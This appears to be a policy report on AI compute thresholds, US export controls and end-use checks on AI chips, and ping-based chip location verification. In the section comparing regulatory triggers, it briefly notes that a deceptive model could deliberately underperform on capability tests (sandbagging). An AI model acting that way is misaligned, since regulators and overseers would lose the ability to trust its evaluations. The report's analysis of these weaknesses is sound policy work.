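The case for a compute threshold is even weaker in biology. Heim and Koessler note that specialised tools, such as those that predict protein structures, use about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and that data quality matters much more to their capabilities. There is little research on whether scaling laws hold for these tools. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute thresholds for biological models, such as the American threshold of 10^23 operations, made sense.

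### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of how fast better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year.

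If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10^25 operations today will take 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. A tenfold reduction takes log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years. It takes 1.7 years at Amodei's fourfold rate and 2.2 years at Epoch's rate.

EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with its threshold of 10^25 operations, in December 2023. If the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year, an ability that took 10^25 operations then would take about 3.7 × 10^23 in December 2026, a 27-fold reduction. The cost of training falls faster than the operation count because chips also improve. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10^25 operations at about $7 million, using optimistic rental prices for 2024, and cite an estimate that the price of an operation halves every 2.1 years. After 2.1 years, a developer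 would therefore need about a tenth of the operations at half the price per operation, for a total cost of about $350,000.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, fifty times the EU threshold. Over the years, a fixed threshold covers more models that are unremarkable for their time, while the models just below it become more capable.

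A single yearly rate of improvement in training efficiency may overstate how quickly dangerous abilities become available to small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In his hypothetical example, a mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If real improvements follow this pattern, a developer with a small cluster gains less from them than that rate suggests.

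The price of using AI is falling much faster than training efficiency is improving, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* treats that threefold figure as independent confirmation of the training estimates, but it describes the cost of running models.

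Anyone who applied the 13-fold rate to a training threshold would wrongly conclude that a tenfold reduction takes eleven months instead of 25. The price of use still matters, because it determines how many people can afford a dangerous ability once some model has it.

### Distillation, reinforcement learning and inference compute

Scaling laws describe pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data. Heim and Koessler cited estimates that later improvements, such as fine-tuning, can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% more compute, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from a small robotics model. They therefore proposed counting only pre-training compute and allowing for later gains when choosing the threshold. They expected these gains to be steady, but not to let a model catch up with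 one pre-trained on many times more compute.

Reinforcement learning has since made that expectation less reliable. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems, and whatever led to correct answers is strengthened. DeepSeek turned its existing model V3 into R1 this way, using a fifth of R1's total training compute after the main run. R1 is much better than V3 at difficult mathematics, but a regulator who saw only their compute totals would think the two models were nearly equal.

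Reasoning models also tend to do better when they use more compute on each question. This inference compute does not add to the training total, so a model that is harmless on a small inference budget can be dangerous on a larger one. The Firefox attacks, at about $1,000 each, depended on the budget as well as the model. Bommasani and colleagues cite the shift towards inference as one reason not to use training compute alone. Regulators could also monitor inference, but only in data centres, because it leaves no trace in the model.

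Distillation further weakens the link between training compute and capability, because it can give small models abilities that once required far more training compute, and many of the most useful models are small. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 used more than 10^25 operations in training, but that the smaller o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini probably used fewer.

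Defenders of thresholds can reply that a distilled model needs a teacher model, and that if the teacher is above the threshold, the regulator can learn of an ability there before it reaches smaller models. This helps only if the regulator then looks for the ability in smaller models and has jurisdiction over the teacher's developer.

### How many models the thresholds cover

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list is the fullest public list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. It names 33 models, and Epoch could not rule out another 22. Two of the 33, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, are estimated to exceed 10^26, and Grok 4 brings the number above that level to at least three. Only forecasts are available for December 2026. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 77 models above 10^25 and 24 above 10^26 by the end of 2026.

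| Date | Above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's list | 33, plus 22 uncertain | 2 |
| End of 2025, forecast | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| End of 2026, forecast | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2027, forecast | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| End of 2028, forecast | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The forecasts are Kumar and Manning's medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. They projected that the total compute available for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of each year's total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in later years. Then they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically used about 90% of training compute. Finally, they drew models at random until the compute for each size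 range ran out, and repeated the exercise a thousand times.

Epoch's mid-2025 list has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, which fits the forecast well. Kumar and Manning forecast 23 at the end of 2024 and 45 a year later, and the midpoint is 34. But this was an easy test, because they already knew of about 30 such models when they published. They also report that their method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is weak support because they had fitted it to data from those years. A real test needs a full count for the end of 2026. A count outside the range of 51 to 119 would contradict the forecast.

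Later evidence on chip supply doesn't contradict their assumptions. The lower of the two growth rates they combined, 3.4-fold a year, was based on the assumptions that the world's stock of AI computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year and that a rising share of it would go to AI work. Epoch AI's figures for October 2026 show that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

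Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a different method and reached a similar result, projecting about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its 2027 estimate ranges from about 10 if investment stalls to about 80 if it booms. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate data.

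The database leaves out many smaller or obscure models, so the forecasts may be too low. It also counts a base model and its later variants as one entry, as with DeepSeek's V3 and R1, so a regulator that counted variants separately would have a longer list. However, the forecasts also include models that their developers train and offer only in China, and neither the EU nor the United States would regulate those.

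Outsiders are also unsure which side of a threshold a model is on. Epoch AI rated only nine of its 33 compute estimates as high-precision and gave no figure for eight models. Even records labeled "confident" in Epoch's main database are accurate only to within a factor of three, so the true value behind an estimate of 2 × 10^25 could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25. Developers know their totals far better, which is why the law requires them to report.

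None of these counts measures how many of the models are dangerous. The list includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model trained with almost exactly 10^25 operations, but leaves out o4-mini, and Inflection-2 is very unlikely to need testing more. A threshold set relative to the largest training run would drop such models as they age. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run to stay roughly constant to 2028, at about 14 to 16 a year, with a range of 6 to 35.

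### Compute against the alternatives

Heim and Koessler rate eleven possible triggers, and the table shows their ratings for the five most relevant here. "Effective compute" is the amount of training compute a model would have needed if methods had not improved.

| Trigger | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of evasion | Known before training? | Can outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
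| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | High |
| Effective compute | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | Medium |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes | Medium |

These ratings are first-pass judgements, not measurements. Compute's clearest advantage is that it can be known before training. Of the other four measures, only risk estimates are also available then, and they are hard to make well. With early notice, a regulator can ask for protection against theft while the model is still in training. But the regulator won't know from the notice what the model will be able to do, and forecasts of that are unreliable. For example, according to Bogaart and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on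 Epoch AI's combined capability index in 2026 than would have been expected from an earlier trend for reasoning models.

Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but Heim and Koessler rate them generously in their table, given that they call such testing very challenging in the text. Small changes in the wording of a question can change the result, and failing to find an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it. A company could choose convenient tests, and a deceptive model could deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that abilities that could speed up AI research itself have become harder to test.

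Developer revenue is easy to audit and known well in advance, but it has little to do with how dangerous a model is. Bommasani and colleagues caution against general company measures such as headcount, because a small company can build an influential model, as DeepSeek did, and a large firm in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. The revenue conditions in the Californian and New York laws therefore spare small companies but don't help identify dangerous models.

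Spending on compute is a better measure of a developer than revenue. It covers pre-training, reinforcement learning, distillation and inference, so a company can't avoid a spending trigger by moving work from one to another. The leading developers would be easy to identify. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. But the trigger would identify only the company, and the regulator would still have to decide which of its models to examine. It would also miss a small firm that fine-tuned someone else's open-weight model for hacking.

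The number of users is a good guide to harms that grow with use, such as errors in a system that millions of people rely on. The EU already uses this measure for online platforms, which take on extra duties at 45 million monthly users. The measure works badly for rare catastrophes, because a single user may be enough to cause one, and a thief can steal a model before it has any users. Developers of open-weight models also may not know how many people use their models.

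How well any trigger works also depends on who checks it. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York rule on AI that let companies decide whether it covered them, and few complied. Training compute has an advantage here only if someone outside the company, such as a cloud provider, can see the chip records.

Combining triggers helps when each one makes up for a weakness in another. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing compute with capability tests to find the most capable models, and with user numbers to find the most widely used. A law that requires a model to meet two conditions exempts more harmless models than a law that requires only one, but it also misses more dangerous ones.

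### Crude filters and cheap tests

In response to the criticism that compute thresholds are crude, Heim and Koessler argue that a crude trigger is acceptable if the duties attached to it are light and reversible. Crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should determine which safety measures the developer must take. Some precautions, such as stronger cybersecurity, can begin at the threshold as long as the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would then face only some paperwork and a round of tests.

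The EU's system only partly fits this description, because the full systemic-risk duties apply until a provider persuades the Commission to lift them. Heim and Koessler saw a closer fit in 2024, because they expected the Act's codes of practice to vary the required safety measures according to test results.

Their reply deals with harmless models above the threshold, but not with dangerous models below it, which never trigger the tests. A regulator can reduce that problem by lowering the threshold, and Heim and Koessler suggest setting it about ten times lower to allow for future improvements after pre-training. By Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2026, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations would raise the number of models covered from 24 to 77. To keep covering the capabilities that took 10^25 operations in December 2023, the threshold would have to fall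 to about 3.7 × 10^23. By May 2025, Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23.

Whether several hundred models are too many to test depends on how much work the tests take. Heim and Koessler say that thorough capability evaluations take significant effort, so a regulator using a threshold that low would need a quick standard test to decide which models get the full evaluation. The regulator would also have to test a sample of models below the threshold for dangerous abilities to find out how many dangerous models the threshold misses.

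## End-use checks on exported AI chips

The United States is well placed to monitor who holds AI chips abroad because American companies design most of those that cross borders. US export law applies to these chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, and since 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. In the winter of 2025–2026, the US government began to license some sales of Nvidia H200 chips to Chinese companies. A hypothetical sale of 1,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company would pass through every stage of the system.

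### From performance limit to licence

Whether the seller needs a licence depends first on the chip. American rules assign each chip a "total processing performance" score, which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 16,000. Since October 2023, chips that score 4,800 or more have been controlled, with a lower limit for chips that pack their performance into a small area of silicon. The H200 scores about the same in 8-bit arithmetic, so the rule avoids the ambiguity about number formats that affects cluster thresholds.

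Designers can build chips to fit under a published limit. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that it is one-sixth as powerful as the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let companies export the H20 without a licence until 2025, when it restricted the chip. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on the H200 and comparable chips, replacing a presumption that it would refuse a licence for China with case-by-case review.

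Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination and the buyer. The same 1,000 chips could go to an ordinary company in Singapore without one, unless its parent was Chinese, BIS had blacklisted it, or BIS had sent the seller an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for that customer. Much of the trade that worries investigators begins with a sale that needed no official approval.

For the sale to China, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the chips, the buyer, any companies in between and the intended use. According to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025 and took 62 days on average. Analysts can compare the names with intelligence and with the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign organisations, but the application covers only the parties the seller chose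 to declare.

Pressure to approve sales can also weaken the review. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the Commerce Department give the other reviewing agencies all relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions, and the department agreed.

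In an end-user statement, the buyer names who will hold the chips, describes what they are for, and promises not to pass them on without permission. For larger licensed sales to China, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce issues the statement. American officials can hold the buyer to the statement, but it proves nothing by itself. Tang and Tran point out that shell companies can hide who benefits and that the line between commercial and military use is blurred in China.

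Officials can test the statement with a pre-licence check, a visit to the buyer before any chips are shipped. The visit can show whether the company exists and has the premises and power supply for 1,000 chips, but not what the buyer will do later. These checks are also rare. BIS made 54 in fiscal year 2025, about one for every 565 applications.

### Conditions, delivery and inspection

An approved licence comes with conditions. For the H200, according to Tang and Tran, the seller must certify that the export won't materially delay American orders or take factory capacity from American customers. Total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to users in the United States. This works like a relative compute threshold, because the ceiling rises as shipments to American users increase.

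The end-use conditions require the licence holder to identify and document the downstream users, restrict resale, disclose anyone who will use the chips remotely and prevent unauthorised remote access. They go further than a traditional licence, which covers who receives an item. However, their effect depends on audits inside China, where American officials have little leverage. Tang and Tran consider it structurally very difficult to verify how a Chinese buyer uses the chips.

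Licensed H200s travel from Taiwan to China through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government also collects a 25% tariff. That gives officials one good chance to identify the chips and match them to the licence. But most AI chips sold abroad never enter the United States. In Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explains that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. The chip can be diverted at any of those transactions, and American police can't easily intervene in most of them.

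After delivery, an officer may visit the site for a post-shipment verification. The 1,000 chips would fill 125 servers of eight chips each, few enough for an inspector to count the chips and check their serial numbers. But the visit only shows where the chips are that day. If the buyer moves them the following week, US officials won't know until the next visit, if there is one. This is why there is interest in technical tracking and in the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress that would require it.

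### Officers, checks and chips

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, of which 1,786 were post-shipment verifications. A year earlier, its officers made over 1,400 checks in 60 countries, according to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). These totals cover every kind of dual-use good, and BIS doesn't say how many concerned AI chips.

The same amendment reports only 11 export control officers abroad in 2025. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65, and that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin". The two figures may not cover the same posts. Export control officers carried out about 88% of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620, which is about 147 each if there were 11 officers and 65 each if there were 25. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122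 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* found that one officer was responsible for all of South-East Asia and Australia, a region it calls central to AI chip smuggling.

Staff from outside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carry out some end-use checks. In a review of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that some inspectors came from the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that promotes American exports, and had no guidance on separating potentially conflicting duties. GAO warned that BIS therefore lacked reasonable assurance that these checks were impartial.

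Licences for China alone give an idea of how many chips there are to track. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes government records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved 879,868, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and its subsidiaries. If BIS had used all of its 2025 checks on those chips, each check would have had to cover about 480. One visit to a large data centre can cover far more than that, so checking them all isn't necessarily impossible, but it gets much harder when the chips are in small lots at many addresses.

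Chips approved for export have also not always been shipped. The records run from December 2025 to May 2026, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) says the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that very few H200s had shipped, against licences worth roughly $10 billion (Legis1, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them in November (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). At any of these dates, the number of licences would have been a poor guide to how much computing power China had gained.

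### Penalties

If a check or an investigation finds a breach, BIS can fine the company, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, puts the maximum civil fine at twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told Congress that this was not enough to deter violators. If a seller makes a profit of 50% of the sale price on diverted chips, even a fine of twice the sale price outweighs that profit on average only if the chance of paying it is above one in four.

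Prison is a stronger deterrent for individuals whom American courts can reach. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but some of the cases involved guns for Mexico and aircraft parts for Venezuela. Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The largest civil cases that officials cite involved design software and chipmaking equipment. The rise in penalties is good evidence of tougher enforcement in general, but weak evidence of how likely a smuggler of AI chips is to get caught.

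The holder of a diverted chip may face no penalty. At the July hearing, Representative Bill Huizenga challenged Kessler about May BIS guidance that, according to Legis1, appeared to let Chinese companies keep smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.

### Approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule

Checking each shipment is slow, so BIS also approves some buyers in advance. Under its validated end-user programme, which it extended to data centres in 2024, approved organisations can receive certain goods without individual licences. An operator seeking approval discloses its owners, customers and security arrangements, and accepts reporting duties and on-site reviews. Officials learn more about a site this way than from separate licence applications, and they can threaten to withdraw approval. BIS has done so outside AI, removing three Chinese facilities from the programme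 at the end of 2025 (Miller & Chevalier, 2026). The programme's weakness is that nobody examines each chip sale to an approved operator.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025, would have turned this approach into a worldwide system. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners could buy chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained largely barred from buying them. The rule capped each remaining country's total imports through 2027 at about 790 million points of processing performance, or about 50,000 H100 chips. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap.

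The rule let approved data-centre companies exceed its caps on each country's AI hardware if they met security and reporting standards and their sites underwent continuing checks. A company from the partner group could place at most a quarter of its AI computing power outside that group, and at most 7% in any one country outside it. The rule also required a licence to export the parameters of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

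The caps would still have allowed large training runs. At 40% utilisation, 50,000 H100s perform about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, so a country that put its whole allowance into one cluster could have trained a 10^26-operation model in about 58 days. The rule would have slowed the growth of large computing industries abroad without keeping any country below the American reporting threshold. It also relied on BIS's count of each country's chips, which would have missed smuggled chips.

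In May 2025, days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements were due to apply, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, so nobody learned how well it would have worked. BIS has since called the rule a "regulatory disaster" that would have alienated partners, and has turned to separate agreements instead. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have promised to meet security conditions in return for chips, and several trade agreements require the other country to align its export controls with American ones and cooperate on enforcement. Separate agreements are easier to conclude than a common system, but companies can look for the country with the weakest terms.

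### Evidence of diversion

Evidence that restricted chips reach China comes from criminal cases, commercial records and statistical models. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the American research organisation C4ADS, draws on Chinese procurement notices, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. The reported amounts differ widely because each type of evidence measures something different.

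| Evidence | Period | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro case (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Charged March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | What prosecutors accuse three people of conspiring to export |
| Procurement notices (Kondi) | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips, $1.7 million | Purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes |
| Trade records (Kondi) | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, about $13.4 million | Chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China |
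| Statistical estimate (Tavenner) | 2024 and 2025 | More than 450,000 chips | An inferred total that includes undetected smuggling |

Prosecutions offer the most detailed evidence, because investigators can obtain company records and a court will test them. The Super Micro case, which involves a co-founder of the American server maker, is still an unproven accusation. At the price of about $30,000 a chip implied by the procurement notices, the alleged $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 chips, though the real number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts. Feldgoise says that indictments and press investigations have revealed more than ten schemes. These set a minimum for the total, which depends partly on how many investigators BIS has to find them.

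Commercial records show routes and buyers that have not led to criminal charges. Kondi found that most of the universities and institutes had ties to the Chinese government and the country's defence industry. Assuming a price of $30,000 per chip, the two sets of records account for about 500 chips, roughly a thousandth of the statistical estimate. Kondi says the findings almost certainly understate the true volume, since they count only chips named in documents. The findings are strong evidence that diversion happens, but they reveal almost nothing about its scale.

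Purchases by an intermediary are harder to interpret. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, according to press reports that Kondi cites. Senior Democratic senators put its purchases at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025, in a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published on 2 December. The larger figure covers the shorter period, so the two figures probably count different transactions. Neither measures diversion, because a cloud company may simply install the chips it buys. The Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation of Megaspeed but has not published charges.

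The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June, voluntarily, it says. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Nvidia as saying that BIS had neither blacklisted Megaspeed nor sent an "is informed" letter. For about a year, then, the government suspected a very large buyer but did not use its powers to stop the sales. A letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026) cites press reports that the inquiry passed to the Justice Department and changed course after Nvidia representatives contacted Commerce officials.

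Public accounts have become less useful for spotting such buyers. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed over $23 billion of revenue, 18% of its total, to customers billed in Singapore, and noted that the products almost always went elsewhere. The next year it began reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters and stopped listing Singapore separately. Nvidia said the new method gave a better picture of its business.

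Researchers can only estimate undetected chip diversion with models. The figure of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 is useful as an order of magnitude, but Tavenner, who reports it for CSET, calls it "one estimate" and does not say who produced it or give a range. Feldgoise names Epoch AI and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, as the groups that have built such models. CNAS had earlier estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of 140,000.

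Estimates of the number of smuggled chips are uncertain mostly because the share of smuggling that goes undetected is unknown. Feldgoise says it matters a great deal whether that share is 50% or 90%. If investigators had found 50,000 chips, the total would be 100,000 at 50% and 500,000 at 90%. More prosecutions would raise the number of known smuggled chips but would not show what share remains undetected.

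If the estimate is about right, the diverted chips are about 2% of the world's stock, which Epoch AI puts at 20.2 million frontier chips, but they still provide a large amount of computing power. If each was as fast as an H100 and all of them worked in one cluster at 40% utilisation, they could complete 10^26 operations in about six and a half days. Smugglers' customers are unlikely to have assembled such a cluster, but a tenth of the chips could do the same work in about nine weeks, which is within the usual length of a large training run. Diversion on this scale could therefore allow a developer to train a model above the American thresholds without the training site appearing in any register of declared sites.

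Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO acknowledges chip smuggling in public grilling at US Senate* (2026). The News International's *Nvidia chips may be smuggled, says Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that he described a vast supply chain with "sources of leakages". According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Huang had conceded in a closed House interview two days earlier that some chips had gone to China.

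Huang (2026) was more guarded in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*. He said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. The acknowledgement settles whether smuggling exists, since the company with the most to lose from it now agrees that it does, but it doesn't narrow the estimates of scale.

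### China's draft controls

China also regulates technology after export. Its Export Control Law of 2020 requires foreign end users of controlled goods to promise not to change the goods' use or pass them on without permission, much like an American end-user statement. On 16 October 2026, China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not access to it through a website, app or programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. China's commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

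The American system tracks hardware, while much of the Chinese draft concerns software and knowledge, which inspectors can't count. China will therefore find it harder to check the end use of its exports. Both governments now accept that an exporting state may set conditions on AI technology even after it has crossed the border. That gives negotiators some common ground, though neither country has accepted the other's inspections of its AI industry.

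### Safety or rivalry

A critic can object that none of this is a safety policy, because its purpose is to keep the United States ahead of China. American politicians often describe it that way. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, says the country must not lose the race to control machine intelligence. Several of the H200 conditions protect American customers' supply, and the tariff raises money. The government has also bargained with the controls. Under an agreement with China, Legis1 reports, the government suspended for a year a rule that extended the Entity List to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Tang and Tran find it unclear whether the United States wants to cap China's AI capability, slow its growth or merely influence how it develops.

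Defenders of the controls can reasonably reply that keeping powerful AI from a rival's armed forces is a form of safety, at least for the country that does it. Senator Elizabeth Warren defended the controls on that ground while also calling for limits on AI development in general. Information gathered out of rivalry can also support cooperation later. The United States and the Soviet Union built spy satellites to watch each other and then used them to verify arms-control treaties. Similarly, a reliable record of where chips are would help a safety regulator, whatever the reason for compiling it.

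The reply is stronger for records of where chips are than for records of how they are used. The H200 conditions that Tang and Tran describe restrict who may use the chips, but they don't require disclosure of how many operations a training run will take or whether the developer will test the model for dangerous abilities. An inspector could therefore find that a site met every condition even while it was training a hazardous model.

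Rivalry also limits how far the checks can reach. Tang and Tran warn that closer monitoring raises counterintelligence concerns in the buyer's country and gives it another reason to rely on its own chips. Beijing has reportedly told some companies to buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. Estimates they cite imply that Chinese factories would make fewer than half a million chips comparable to the H200 in 2026. Those chips are made and sold within China, so American officers do not check where they end up.

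## Verifying where AI chips are

Officials need a cheap, repeatable way to track chips between inspections. The leading proposal is to have each chip respond to a timed signal sent over the internet. Specialists call this ping-based location verification, after the "ping" network engineers use to test whether a distant computer is responding. It is one of the methods that could satisfy the new chip-tracking requirements in a defence bill that the US Congress was close to passing in December 2026.

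### Turning a delay into a distance

The method relies on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip and on "landmark" servers, trusted computers whose positions the verifier knows. A landmark server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its key and returns it. The server checks the signature to confirm that this particular chip answered. Because the number is random, nobody could have prepared the answer beforehand. The server also records how long the exchange took.

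Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. The signal has to go there and back, so the limit on the chip's distance is:

maximum distance = 200 km per millisecond × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip's reply reaches a server 10 milliseconds after the server sends a request, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away.

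Suppose a seller declares that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur. Southern China is more than 1,500 km away, so a chip there would take at least 15 milliseconds to respond to a Kuala Lumpur server through fibre. A response in 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 500 km of the server, which rules out China without revealing which building the chip is in. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within about a millisecond to rule out China.

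*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), treats showing that a chip is outside a restricted country as easier than finding a chip that could be anywhere. The first takes one fast exchange with a well-placed server, while the second takes many servers and still leaves several security problems unsolved. IAPS thinks the ability to show that a chip is outside a restricted country is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

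Additional servers narrow the area because the chip must be within range of all of them. If two servers 1,500 km apart each get a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is somewhere in the overlap of two circles with a radius of 1,000 km. The overlap is about a seventh of the area of either circle.

Network delays further widen the area where the chip could be, because cables seldom run straight and data waits in queues along the way. If a chip is 300 km from the server but its traffic follows a 900 km route and loses a millisecond in queues, the reply takes 10 milliseconds and the server can only place the chip within 1,000 km. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the challenge adds another 100 km. A verifier can repeat the ping and keep the fastest reply, which removes some of the queueing delay but not the delay from the indirect route.

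Assuming that ordinary traffic covers only, say, 100 km per millisecond corrects for these delays and gives a tighter estimate, but a smuggler can exploit it. IAPS warns about "dark fibre", unused cable that someone can lease to avoid congestion and detours. A reply from a chip 1,500 km away could arrive in 15 milliseconds over a straight private cable, and the corrected formula would place the chip within 750 km. Radio links are faster than fibre, at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a verifier worried about a determined government would have to allow 1,500 km for the 10-millisecond reply.

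The other serious weakness is that someone might copy the key out of the chip. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur could then respond to pings in place of a chip in Shenzhen. IAPS expects the method to deter most smugglers but not the most technically advanced ones. It proposes pairing the pings with a central registry of chips and their declared locations, which would make large-scale cheating harder.

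### The alternatives

Manufacturers have long tracked valuable shipments by hand. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes employees who watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This method is expensive, open to abuse and hard to apply to millions of chips. Newer proposals rely instead on inspectors, parcels, cameras or signals.

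| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | An inspector visits and checks serial numbers | Costs staff time and needs permission to enter |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends selected chips to an inspector | Shows that the owner can retrieve a chip, not where it was running |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the chips on camera | The owner controls what the camera sees |
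| Inventory tools | Software lists the chips that an owner has installed | Depends on honest records from the owner |
| Satellite positioning | The chip works out its position from GPS signals and reports it | Signals may not reach into data centres, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them |
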